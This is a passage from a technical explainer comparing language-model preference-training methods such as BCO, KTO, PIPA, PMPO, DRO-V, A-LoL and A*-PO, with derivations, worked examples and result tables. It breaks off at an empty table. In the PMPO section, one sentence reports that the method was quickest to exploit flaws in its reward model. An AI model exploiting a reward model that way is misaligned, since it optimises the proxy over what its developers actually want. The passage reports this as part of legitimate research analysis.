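BCO's δ can be negative, unlike KTO's reference point z₀. This matters because the average implicit reward of the reference policy's responses equals −β·KL(π_ref‖π_θ), which falls as training moves the policy away from the reference. In Jung and colleagues' KTO training run with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, z₀ dropped to zero early.

Suppose training has brought a good response to an implicit reward of −1 and a bad one to −3. A classifier with δ = 0 pushes the good response up with a strength of 0.73 and the bad one down with only 0.05, so it mostly pulls the policy back towards where it started. With δ = −2, both pushes have a strength of 0.27. In the experiments, KTO and the classifier with δ = 0 stayed closer to the reference policy, while BCO moved about as far as DPO.

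BCO also uses log σ where KTO uses σ. Making the same change in KTO had lowered its scores on mathematics and reasoning. Jung and colleagues mainly measured chat quality, so their results do not necessarily conflict with that finding.

### Where the good and bad examples come from

The proof adds the losses of a good and a bad response to the same prompt. Averaging the two losses over separate datasets gives the same result only if both datasets have the same mix of prompts, which is usually not true of user feedback. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the example of a model that is good at writing and poor at coding. Its thumbs-up would come mostly from writing prompts and its thumbs-down mostly from coding prompts. The classifier could then lower its loss by recognising the kind of prompt, and the policy would become less likely to give the coding answers in the data, even the best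 ones.

When the good and bad examples have different mixes of prompts, a standard remedy is to weight each bad example by its prompt's frequency among the good examples divided by its frequency among the bad ones. Hugging Face's software has an optional setting for matching the two sets of prompts using an embedding model, a network that places similar texts close together. Weighting can't help with a kind of prompt that appears in only one set.

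Jung and colleagues' experiments hardly test this problem, because every prompt in their data had two responses. They split each pair from UltraFeedback and Capybara, a set of conversations, into a good and a bad example, then trained Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the results. KTO and the unshifted classifier improved on imitation but generally fell short of DPO, while BCO roughly matched DPO.

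They also used HelpSteer2, in which people rate each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. They counted a 4 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the two small ones. A plausible reason is that DPO trains the model to favour a response rated 2 over one rated 1, whereas BCO trains it to treat both as bad. The table shows results for two models that had already had preference training. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length, and the Arena-Hard scores are win rates against an early version of GPT-4.

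| Method | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen 7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen 7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.9 | 26.9 | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 | 30.5 | 50.6 |

The Arena-Hard scores have margins of about 2 points either way, so BCO's lead over DPO there is suggestive at most.

The HelpSteer2 comparison may also have weighted KTO's examples wrongly. About 61% of the labels were thumbs-down, and Jung and colleagues write that they corrected for this in KTO by setting λ_U, the weight on thumbs-down examples, to 1.58. If that description is accurate, the correction made the imbalance worse, leaving the thumbs-up examples with 0.4 times the total weight of the thumbs-down ones. KTO's inventors recommend 1 to 1.5 times. Longer answers may also have helped BCO with the AI judge.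 On Capybara, the small Llama model averaged 417 tokens per answer after BCO, 387 after DPO and 323 after KTO.

Some developers use BCO alongside DPO. *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained on large preference datasets with DPO alone could repeat themselves and fail to reason sensibly. It combines DPO with BCO, which judges each response on its own, and with imitation of the preferred responses. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) describes using the same mixture to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Adding BCO and imitation makes sense because their losses change when both responses' log-ratios fall by the same amount, while the DPO loss doesn't.

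### A pointwise score inside DPO

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, derive single labels from DPO without a bound. If a share p of people prefer y₁ to y₂, and d is the gap between the implicit rewards, the expected DPO loss is

−p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) = −(p − ½)d − ½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

The last term doesn't depend on labels and is smallest at d = 0, so it keeps the policy close to the reference policy. Averaging the other term over all opponents gives each response its own score: its chance of beating a random response, minus ½. A thumbs-up can then count as a noisy reading of +½ and a thumbs-down as −½.

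The resulting method, PRO, treats all the responses missing from the data as one large response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the others. The label-free term therefore takes little compute. With 100 bad labels for every good one, PRO performed about as well as with balanced labels. However, PRO first subtracts the average label from each label, which gives a score of zero when a prompt has only one response. The derivation therefore needs either several responses per prompt or an average shared between prompts.

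### PIPA: learning the share of good responses

*PIPA* (Wang, Li and Liu, 2025) treats alignment as estimating the probability distribution of responses to a prompt, given that they are good. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the policy that makes the good responses in the data most probable. This is plain imitation and ignores bad responses. Learning from bad responses requires a prior assumption that connects them with the good ones.

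PIPA-M assumes that good and bad responses together follow the reference policy. Let g(x) be the share of responses to prompt x that are good. Bayes' rule then gives

P(good | x,y) = g(x) · π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

and training fits this probability to the labels by cross-entropy. The value of g comes from a small extra output on the same network, which adds less than 1% to its parameters.

If the reference policy solves a problem 20% of the time, g is 0.2. Each correct answer should then become five times as likely, and the probability of each wrong answer should fall to zero. If every answer to a prompt is good, g is 1 and nothing should change. PIPA-M handles this case correctly, unlike KTO, because g is the normaliser. If a response's reward is β log P(good | x,y), then Z(x) is the average of P(good | x,y) over the reference policy's responses. That average is g(x), so V*(x) = β log g(x).

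PIPA-N assumes instead that only the bad responses follow the reference policy, which gives

P(good | x,y) = σ(log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + log[g(x)/(1 − g(x))])

This is BCO's classifier with β = 1 and a separate shift for each prompt, δ(x) = log[(1 − g(x))/g(x)], which the network learns.

Wang and colleagues prove that DPO and KTO make PIPA-N's assumption but fix g in advance. DPO sets g to ½ and maximises the probability of identifying the good response in each pair. KTO sets log[(1 − g)/g] to the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, and maximises the probability of the correct label, whereas PIPA maximises its logarithm. If the KL divergence is 2, KTO in effect assumes that 12% of responses are good. There is no obvious reason why the share of good responses should depend on how far training has moved the policy, and Wang and colleagues call the assumption heuristic.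 Their proofs omit β and so cover DPO and KTO only at β = 1.

The experiments trained two 7-billion-parameter mathematics models, one from DeepSeek and one from Qwen, on correct and incorrect solutions to problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. For DPO, each correct solution was paired with an incorrect one and the rest were discarded. The other methods in the table used all the data.

| Method | GSM8K, DeepSeek | GSM8K, Qwen | MATH, DeepSeek | MATH, Qwen |
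|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (pairs) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| KTO | 76.0 | 64.4 | 46.7 | 47.1 |
| PIPA-M | 79.1 | 74.8 | 51.0 | 52.8 |
| PIPA-N | 81.0 | 74.2 | 52.2 | 52.0 |

PIPA's gains over KTO range from 3 to 10 points. They persisted when every method used only the paired data, except that PIPA-N scored 47.3 on MATH with the Qwen model, slightly below DPO. Wang and colleagues searched over three learning rates for each method, so this comparison is fairer than most.

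In another experiment, which used a label for each step of a solution, fixing g at ½ for the DeepSeek model lowered PIPA-M's GSM8K score from 78.2 to 73.5 and its MATH score from 51.8 to 47.9. A step-by-step version of KTO scored 76.8 and 47.0, so PIPA-M had no clear advantage without the learned g. Replacing the frozen model with a more faithful prior did not help PIPA-M or PIPA-N. The replacement was trained on both good and bad solutions for PIPA-M, and on bad solutions for PIPA-N.

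### PMPO: only good responses, or only bad ones

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, aim at the same distribution as PIPA-M but do not learn g. Their method, PMPO, looks for the policy whose responses are most likely to succeed, using a procedure called expectation-maximisation. It first works out how the reference policy's responses would be distributed if all of them had succeeded:

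π_ref(y|x) · P(good | x,y) / g(x)

PMPO then fits the policy to that distribution by maximum likelihood. With yes-or-no labels, this means imitating the reference policy's good responses. PMPO can therefore learn from good responses alone, without needing a KL penalty.

To learn from bad responses, PMPO replaces P(good | x,y) with 1 − P(bad | x,y). The target becomes everything the reference policy would write, minus the bad part. Fitting the policy to it means raising the probability of all the reference policy's responses while lowering that of the bad ones. Raising the reference policy's responses is the same as lowering KL(π_ref‖π), so the penalty follows from the derivation. For bad responses alone, PMPO maximises

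−(average of log π(y|x) over bad responses) − β · KL(π_ref‖π)

This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction to the usual penalty. It averages over the reference policy's responses, so the penalty is large when the policy gives very low probability to responses that the reference policy would often write. When both kinds of label are available, PMPO weights good responses by α and bad ones by 1 − α.

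The earlier example with responses A, B and C shows why the penalty is necessary. Their reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the only label marks A as bad, it doesn't indicate where A's probability should go. Without a penalty, gradient steps raise B faster than C because B is already more likely, until B has all the probability. With the penalty at β = 2, the best policy gives A nothing, B 0.6 and C 0.4, which keeps B and C in their original proportions. With β = 4, A keeps 0.33.

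To remove exactly the bad part, β must equal one divided by the share of the reference policy's responses that are bad. Half were bad in the example, so β was 2. It would be 10 if 10% were bad and about 1.1 if 90% were. Abdolmaleki and colleagues use the same β for all prompts, so PMPO pushes bad responses down too strongly on easy prompts and too weakly on hard ones.

PMPO was tested on four kinds of problem. On mathematical test functions, the policy proposed four points at a time, and the better two counted as good. PMPO found good solutions from either kind of label alone. In simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid run, it matched or beat the older algorithm it is based on. Learning from bad actions alone required a β above about 1, while learning from good actions alone worked at every value tested.

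In a robot stacking task, PMPO had one labelled action for each situation. Imitating all 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them poor, earned a reward of 24. Adding only the good labels, which covered the first 40,000 attempts, raised the reward to 26, while adding only the bad labels raised it to 77. Adding both raised it to 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the data to make this effect strong.

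The language experiment used PMPO to train the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 500,000 prompts. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The top two were labelled good and the other two bad. Training on both labels was faster than training on either alone and was competitive with DPO. It was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model, and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, began to drop partway through training.

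None of these experiments used labels like a user's thumbs-up. In the language experiment, "good" meant better than the other responses to the same prompt, and in the stacking task it meant better than a learned value for that situation. The labels therefore already accounted for the difficulty of each prompt or situation. PMPO also needs a good estimate of the KL term, which requires text generated by the reference policy or its full set of probabilities for each token.

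### Other people's writing as negative labels

The source of the bad examples matters in BCO. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses BCO to train a model to write like a particular user. The user's past writing supplies the good examples, and other users' writing supplies the bad ones. No one has to label anything, but much of the other users' writing is good, so a classifier that treats it all as bad will penalise competence at the task along with differences in style.

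Their correction, C-BPO, comes from positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of statistics for classifiers that have known positive examples and an unsorted mixture. Suppose a share κ of other people's writing is like the user's own. The average loss from calling their writing bad is then κ times the loss for writing like the user's, plus 1 − κ times the loss for writing that really is different. Solving for the second loss gives

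[L(others) − κ · L(user)] / (1 − κ)

where L is the average loss from calling a set of examples bad. If L(others) is 1.0, L(user) is 1.6 and κ is 0.4, the corrected loss is 0.6. C-BPO adds this to the usual loss on the user's own examples, and replaces it with zero if it is negative.

The table shows results for Mistral-7B on three of the five writing tasks. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with what the user wrote.

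| Method | Abstracts | Reviews | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the user | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.203 |
| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.191 |
| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.197 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.215 |

By this measure, KTO and BCO did worse than simple imitation on all five tasks, and C-BPO did better. C-BPO also beat a method that generates its own bad examples and trains with DPO. As the overlap explanation predicts, KTO and BCO got worse when the other users were similar to the target user, and C-BPO gained most when the other users were very different.

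The correction is less exact than its formula suggests, because it assumes that each piece of other people's writing is either like the user's or unlike it, when most pieces are partly both. Ma and colleagues therefore treat κ as an adjustable setting and estimate it from how similar the users' histories are. When a user had written little, adding more of other people's writing made the results worse. The method also needs access to other users' raw text, which a private or on-device system might not allow.

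## DRO-V: learning each prompt's value alongside the policy

Richemond and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), a framework that learns the missing constant, V*(x), from the data along with the policy. In DRO-V, the version they recommend, one network is the policy and a second network predicts V*(x) from the prompt.

### The squared loss

DRO starts from the identity that links the reward, V* and the log-ratio at the optimum. It takes the amount by which a policy π and a value V miss this equality, and squares it:

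L(π, V) = ½ · average of [r(x,y) − V(x) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]²

The average runs over the prompts and responses in the data. The quantity in square brackets is the residual.

Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and V* are the only pair that minimises this loss, provided the data can contain exactly the responses that the reference policy can produce. A square is never negative, and the optimal pair brings the loss to zero, so no pair can do better. Any pair that reaches zero must give every response the probability π_ref · exp(r/β) divided by exp(V(x)/β), and these probabilities add up to one only if V(x) equals V*(x). Training can therefore adjust the two networks separately, without enforcing any link between them.

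The condition on the data is hard to meet. Take the earlier example with β = 1, where responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. If the data contain only B, a value of 1 with an unchanged policy fits them perfectly, but so does a value of 0 with a policy that raises B's probability to 0.82. The optimal policy gives B a probability of 0.29. A dataset with one response per prompt has this ambiguity at every prompt, so the value network has to estimate each prompt's value by generalizing from similar prompts. The theorem doesn't guarantee how accurate those estimates will be.

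Richemond and colleagues also work out how much harm a wrong value does. Let π_V be the policy that minimises the loss when V stays fixed, and let μ(y|x) be the probability of a response in the data. Then for every response

|log(π_V(y|x)/π*(y|x))| ≤ (2/β) · max |(V^π(x) − V(x)) · (1 − π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x))|

where the maximum is over responses and V^π is the value that would fit π_V best. The error is small if V is close to V^π. It is also small if the policy gives responses about the same probabilities as they have in the data, however bad V is. A small β magnifies the bound.

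In the three-response example with data from the reference policy, leaving out the value network fixes V at 0 instead of 1.03. The policy that minimizes this loss raises C's probability only to 0.36 instead of 0.53, and raises B's to 0.34 when it should fall.

### Why the value is more than a baseline

Both networks learn from the residual. The value network raises V(x) when the residual is positive and lowers it when the residual is negative, so it settles at the average of r − β · log-ratio over the responses to that prompt. The policy moves in the direction

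(r − V) · ∇log π − (β/2) · ∇(log(π/π_ref))²

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The first term makes a response more likely if its reward exceeds V, in proportion to the excess. The second pulls the log-ratio back towards zero. They balance when β times the log-ratio equals r − V.

At the start of training every log-ratio is zero, so the value network first learns the average reward, which is 0.70 in the example. B's reward of 1 is higher, so the first updates make B more likely. As the policy shifts towards C, V rises to 1.03 and B's probability falls to slightly below its starting value.

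The first term looks like the standard reinforcement learning practice of subtracting a baseline from the reward to reduce noise. When the policy learns from responses it has just generated, any baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average update unchanged, because its effects on the different responses cancel out.

With offline data, these pushes generally add up to the gradient of imitation, which makes the policy copy the dataset. If V is too low, the policy gets an extra push to copy every response in the data, and if V is too high, it moves away from all of them, including the good ones. Richemond and colleagues therefore keep the value term, even though similar-looking algorithms could do without it. For the same reason, their squared penalty has the same gradient as the usual KL penalty only when the data come from the current policy.

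PPO also trains a value network, the critic. The critic predicts how much reward the current policy will earn, given the prompt and the response so far, and PPO makes a token more likely if the outcome is better than predicted. If the reward includes the KL penalty, the critic's prediction for a prompt alone approaches V*, which DRO-V's value network also estimates, as the policy approaches the optimum. But PPO generates new responses throughout training, so an inaccurate critic mainly makes learning noisier, whereas an inaccurate value in DRO-V changes the policy that training arrives at.

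### Why each prompt needs its own value

Suppose the reward is the share of users who approve of an answer, and the model's answers average 90% on an easy prompt and 20% on a hard one. Training should make an answer with 80% approval less likely on the easy prompt, because it is worse than usual there, and an answer with 40% approval more likely on the hard prompt, because it is better than usual. A learner that compared both answers only with the average across the two prompts, 55%, would do the opposite.

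The exact threshold is V*, not the average. Since V* is never below the average, the answer to the easy prompt should become less likely at any β. The answer to the hard prompt should become more likely unless β is small and the model can give even better answers.

Richemond and colleagues tested this by giving some models a single value for the whole batch. They also tested whether one network could serve as both policy and value function, using the policy's output scores as values. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each version's responses to the starting model's after 10,000 training steps.

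| | One value per batch | Separate values |
|---|---|---|
| Two networks | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| One shared network | 57.6% | 55.5% |

Separate values helped by 4.5 percentage points, but only with two networks. Having a second network mattered far more.

One could try to avoid the second network by substituting the best value for the current policy into the loss. The loss then reduces to the variance of r − β · log-ratio among the responses to a prompt, and estimating a variance takes at least two responses. With two, the loss becomes the squared difference between their r − β · log-ratio terms, and V cancels, as in paired training. With only one response per prompt, Richemond and colleagues took the variance across a batch of prompts, which amounts to using the same value for every prompt in the batch. The resulting method, DRO-P, could beat the starting model but did worse than DRO-V.

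### The comparison with KTO

The main experiments used models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters from T5, an older Google family. The data were prompts, responses and numerical scores from UltraFeedback. Google's PaLM 2 judged pairs of responses to 5,000 test prompts.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
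| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

Richemond and colleagues tried three values of β on the smaller model. DRO-V's win rate over the starting model was 70.5% at β = 0.1, 78.9% at 1 and 76.6% at 5. KTO's was 63.5%, 61.9% and 67.5% at the same values. KTO did best at the highest β they tried, so a higher one might have worked better. They reused the best settings for the larger model. DRO-V was not very sensitive to the learning rate. Its win rate stayed between 78.4% and 78.9% at rates from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴, and fell to 73.7% at 10⁻⁵.

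It is unclear how much of DRO-V's lead comes from learning a value for each prompt. Even with a single value per batch and a quarter of the training steps, the two-network version had a higher win rate over the starting model than KTO at its best, 72.1% against 67.5%. Another likely cause is that KTO's labels only recorded whether a response scored above its batch's average, so an excellent response got the same label as one just above average. Length may also have contributed, since DRO-V's response is longer in most of the paper's examples. When asked whether a book review was good or bad, KTO's model answered "Good Review", while DRO-V's wrote a long paragraph that called the tone positive and the sentiment ambivalent.

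Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) later gave both methods the same labels in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems. Each model wrote 20 solutions to every problem, and a program marked them correct or incorrect. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved when the model always picks its most probable next token.

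| Method | GSM8K, Gemma | MATH, Gemma | GSM8K, Qwen | MATH, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7 | 17.0 | 76.6 | 58.6 |
| Imitating correct solutions | 53.6 | 21.7 | 82.0 | 71.4 |
| DPO | 63.5 | 23.2 | 82.0 | 68.2 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 18.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 |
| DRO | 62.9 | 24.6 | 79.9 | 66.9 |
| DQO | 64.5 | 24.9 | 83.0 | 74.2 |

DRO beat KTO in all four columns and came within about 2 points of DPO. This is better evidence for DRO than the UltraFeedback results, because KTO's labels were no cruder than DRO's. The conditions also suited DRO, since the solutions came from the reference policy, which best fits its theorem, and the problems varied widely in difficulty. On Qwen, however, imitating the correct solutions worked better than DRO.

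Ji and colleagues' DQO extends DRO by learning a value after every token. If the whole response counts as a single step, DQO's losses reduce to DRO's. In one solution, the value was between 0.60 and 0.80 for the first four passages, then dropped to 0.10 at the fifth, where the model had written a wrong equation, though no one had labelled that step. DQO also gives more weight to solutions that the current policy has become more likely to write. Without this reweighting in the policy's loss, Gemma's GSM8K score fell from 64.5 to below 59. The weighting of the data makes no difference at the exact minimum of DRO's loss, so the drop shows how far real training can be from the case the theorem describes.

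UltraFeedback has several responses per prompt and the mathematics data had 20, so neither experiment used data like a chatbot's user logs, which have one per prompt.

### Leftover Lunch: a value that stays fixed

Updating a value network as the policy changes is expensive. Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, avoid the cost by learning the value of the reference policy, which never changes. Their method, A-LoL, works as follows:

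1. The reference policy answers a set of prompts, and a reward model scores the answers.
2. A small network on top of the frozen reference policy learns to predict the average score for each prompt.
3. A-LoL subtracts this prediction from the reward of each response in the training data. The difference is the response's advantage.
4. It discards every response whose advantage is not positive.
5. The policy imitates the remaining responses, with more weight on those that have a larger advantage or that the policy has already made more likely. A cap on the second factor prevents extreme updates.

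Like DRO-V, A-LoL sets a separate threshold for each prompt, but the threshold is the reference policy's average reward, which is lower than V*. In the three-response example, A-LoL would keep B and make it more likely, because its reward of 1 is above the average of 0.70. A-LoL ignores responses below the threshold instead of learning from them. These simplifications make it less exact than DRO-V but easier to run, and imitating responses that beat the model's average is a fairly safe way to improve.

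Baheti and colleagues tested A-LoL on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and Anthropic's HH data. They used only the preferred response from each pair, and A-LoL discarded about a third of those. Its average reward on test prompts was 57.3, compared with 55.1 for a version that used the raw reward and 58.6 for DPO. The standard deviation across three random seeds was 0.3 for A-LoL and 0.8 for DPO. PPO reached only 48.0, with very short answers. When people compared the helpfulness of the models' answers with that of the dataset's preferred responses, A-LoL won 53.5% of the time and DPO 47.8%, although DPO's answers were more than 50% longer.

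The filter is most useful when the data are poor. In another experiment, Baheti and colleagues trained chatbots on Reddit replies, using the sum of five automatic scores for qualities such as fluency and safety as the reward. A chatbot trained on upvoted replies with a variant of A-LoL that weights each token separately scored 3.28 out of 5. One trained on downvoted replies still scored 3.18, with A-LoL discarding 48% of those replies.

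### The cost of a second network

DPO needs a policy and a frozen reference model. DRO-V adds a third network, with its own learning rate and errors. In *ShiQ*, Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) object to the memory that extra networks use. The objection has some credibility because Richemond, the DRO paper's first author, also co-wrote *ShiQ*.

ShiQ stores the value inside the policy. A language model gives each possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. Adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the scores is free to carry other information. If v(x) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores for the first token, ShiQ uses

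V(x) = β · (v_θ(x) − v_ref(x))

Putting this V into DRO's residual gives the first term of ShiQ's loss, and the other terms apply the same formula from each later token onwards. DRO had performed badly in its own experiments with a shared network. ShiQ instead measures the level relative to the reference model, so every value starts at zero and a reward of zero causes no update. Clavier and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on the HH data and found that ShiQ reached higher rewards than DRO or DPO. It roughly matched CoPG, a method that compares the scores of two responses.

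*Value-Free Policy Optimization* goes further and calls joint training unstable, because errors in the value distort the policy and vice versa. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* reports that DRO moved both the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 steadily away from the reference policy. The proposed alternative, RPO, calculates a value from the scores of several responses to the same prompt. With GPT-4o as the judge, the RPO-trained Llama model beat the DRO-trained one 89.5% of the time on UltraFeedback prompts.

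The result is hard to interpret. RPO beat plain imitation by nearly the same margin, 89.1%, which suggests that DRO had hardly improved on imitation in these runs. Every method used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 20 times what KTO's inventors recommend for KTO, and too high a rate could also explain the drift. RPO's formula is also flawed because it adds up the reference probabilities of only the responses in the dataset, so its targets put all the policy's probability on those few texts. That makes RPO close to a weighted form of imitation, which the test favoured because the automatic measures compared each model's output with UltraFeedback's top-rated responses.

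### Learned normalisers at larger scale

The largest tests of the idea come from reinforcement learning for reasoning. *FlowRL* (2025) trains the policy together with a small network that predicts log Z(x). Its loss is DRO's squared loss, apart from scaling and some adjustments for long responses. Unlike DRO-V, it generates eight new responses to each prompt. It outperformed its baselines in mathematics on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

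Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, tested whether the learned normaliser contributed to FlowRL's performance. When they replaced its output with random numbers, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.6 to 36.2. In FlowRL's training logs, the gradient exceeded a million on 55 of 421 steps, whereas it never passed 7 with GRPO or their own method. FlowRL also failed to converge on two Qwen3 models with 30 and 235 billion parameters, which activate only part of the network for each token. Liu and colleagues attribute these problems to the normaliser having to learn from scratch within a few hundred steps, while the policy starts out extensively trained and needs only small changes.

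Their method, GFlowRL, drops the network and instead averages r/β minus the log-ratio over the group of fresh responses. It scored 40.9 on the same benchmarks and trained stably on both larger models. But much of the gain at 7 billion parameters came from limiting extreme residuals. Without the limit, GFlowRL scored 37.0, only slightly above FlowRL.

The random-number test is limited evidence about DRO-V because FlowRL learns from nearly on-policy responses. For those, a value that doesn't depend on the response is only a baseline, so replacing it with noise should do little harm on average. With a fixed dataset, the same noise would push the policy towards or away from whole groups of responses at random. The warning about training time does apply to DRO-V, because its value network also has to become accurate before the policy can rely on it. Richemond and colleagues trained theirs for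 20,000 to 40,000 steps, roughly 50 to 100 times as many as in the FlowRL logs.

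## A*-PO and OAPL: estimating each prompt's value by sampling

A*-PO, which Brantley and colleagues introduced in 2025, has no value network. It relies on the fact that the normaliser inside V* is an average over the reference policy's own responses:

V*(x) = β log(average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over responses y from π_ref)

The reference policy never changes, so developers can sample from it before training, estimate each prompt's value once and store it as a single number. OAPL, a later method from some of the same researchers, estimates the value from responses that an older copy of the model generated, then keeps training the model on those responses for up to several hundred updates.

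### The two stages of A*-PO

The first stage prepares the values and the second trains the policy:

1. The reference policy writes N responses to every training prompt. A program gives each response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not.
2. The estimate for each prompt is V̂(x) = β log[(exp(r₁/β) + … + exp(r_N/β))/N].
3. At each training step, the current policy writes one new response to each prompt in the batch.
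4. A gradient step reduces the average of [β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − (r(x,y) − V̂(x))]².

This is DRO's squared loss, except that a stored number replaces the value network and fresh responses replace the fixed dataset. The first stage computes no gradients, so it can run in parallel on software built for fast text generation.

Suppose 2 of 8 responses to a prompt are correct and β = 1/2. Then exp(r/β) is 7.39 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average over the eight is 2.60, its logarithm is 0.95, and multiplying that by β gives V̂ = 0.48. The advantage, which is reward minus value, is therefore 0.52 for a correct answer and −0.48 for a wrong one. Dividing by β gives target log-ratios of 1.05 and −0.95. A policy that meets both targets makes each correct answer 2.8 times as likely as before and raises its accuracy on this prompt from 25% to 71%.

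### Errors in the estimate

The logarithm makes the estimate too low on average, because a sample with too few correct answers lowers the logarithm by more than a sample with too many raises it. If the reference policy solves a problem 25% of the time, V* is 0.48 at β = 1/2, but estimates from eight responses average 0.44. For any one prompt, chance affects the estimate more than this bias does. About one time in ten, all eight answers are wrong and the estimate is 0. About one time in nine, at least four are right and the estimate is 0.72 or higher.

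With a single response, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the estimate is that response's reward. Zhang (2026) points out in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that the value must then come from independent data or a learned predictor. Otherwise the response's reward would be compared with itself, and the advantage would always be zero.

Brantley and colleagues prove that for rewards of 0 or 1 the error is at most of the order of

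β · min(e^(1/β) − 1, 1/p_min) / √N

where p_min is the reference policy's lowest chance of solving any of the training prompts. They leave out constants, and a further factor grows slowly with the number of prompts. At β = 0.001 the exponential is astronomically large, but if p_min is 5%, the other term is only 20. The cap depends on the reward having just two values, and it disappears for rewards with no upper limit. Their main theorem uses this result to bound how far the trained policies fall short of the optimal policy's average reward. The part of the bound that comes from sampling shrinks as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many responses.

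Both results assume that the reference policy has some chance of solving every prompt. When all N answers are wrong, V̂ is 0, so further wrong answers have an advantage of 0 and the policy learns almost nothing from the prompt until a training response happens to be correct. That response has an advantage of 1, the largest possible. Brantley and colleagues dropped such prompts after the first stage. With N = 8, this cut training time by 28% and gave slightly higher accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. But eight failures are weak evidence that the reference policy can't solve a problem, since a problem with a 5% success rate produces eight failures in a row two times out of three.

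Errors in V̂ do less harm than errors in DRO-V's value, because A*-PO trains on fresh responses, for which V̂ is only a baseline. Zhang shows that an error of ε in a prompt's value shifts the average gradient by ε times the average of ∇log π over the training responses. The average of ∇log π is zero when the responses are sampled from the current policy, so the error mostly adds noise.

The noise still matters in practice. In tests on the MATH dataset with a 3-billion-parameter model and N from 1 to 32, training reward rose almost steadily with N, and accuracy on MATH500 levelled off at N = 8. A larger N may help partly because the noise doesn't cancel perfectly, since each batch of 256 responses is used for two updates and, by the second, the responses come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

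### Two values of β

With β = 1/2 throughout, A*-PO's target policy would still get the example problem wrong 29% of the time. Brantley and colleagues instead use β₁ = 1/2 to estimate the value and β₂ = 0.001 in the training loss. A correct answer in the example still has an advantage of 0.52, but its target log-ratio becomes 0.52/0.001, or more than 500. No policy can reach that, because the reference policy is already right a quarter of the time, so correct answers as a group can become at most four times as likely, a log-ratio of 1.39.

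Using 0.001 in both stages would make the targets consistent again, with a log-ratio of 1.39 for the correct answers. But the value would be 0.999 and would hardly depend on the prompt's difficulty. One correct answer in eight would give 0.998, and seven in eight would give 0.9999. Correct answers would have advantages close to zero, so nearly all the learning would come from wrong ones.

The theorem assumes a single β, so it does not directly cover the experiments. The mismatch is less serious than a target of 500 suggests, again because the responses are fresh. The stored value drops out of the average update, and the rest is proportional to the gradient of the usual objective, reward minus β₂ times the KL divergence. The choice of β₁ affects only the noise. The penalty is also small at β₂ = 0.001, since a log-ratio of 20 changes the residual by just 0.02. At these settings, A*-PO is therefore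 close to the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, with a good baseline for each prompt, even though its loss was derived as a regression on the optimal advantage.

The tests of β₁ fit this reading. As β₁ approaches infinity, V̂ becomes the reference policy's average reward, which is 0.25 in the example. Results improved as β₁ decreased from infinity towards 1/8, but Brantley and colleagues warn that still smaller values may set a threshold the model cannot reach. A baseline reduces noise best when it is near the current policy's success rate, and a moderate β₁ gives a value between the starting accuracy and the accuracy that training might achieve. *PVPO* (2025) describes a related method that uses the reference policy's average reward as its baseline and updates it at fixed intervals.

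### Accuracy and training cost

Brantley and colleagues compared A*-PO with PPO, GRPO and REBEL, which fits the policy to the difference between two responses' rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH, without supervised fine-tuning first. On GSM8K, all four methods reached similar accuracy, and A*-PO took about half as long as PPO and GRPO. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH. Memory is the peak share of the processors' memory capacity used, and A*-PO's time includes its first stage.

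| Method | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Hours | Memory | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
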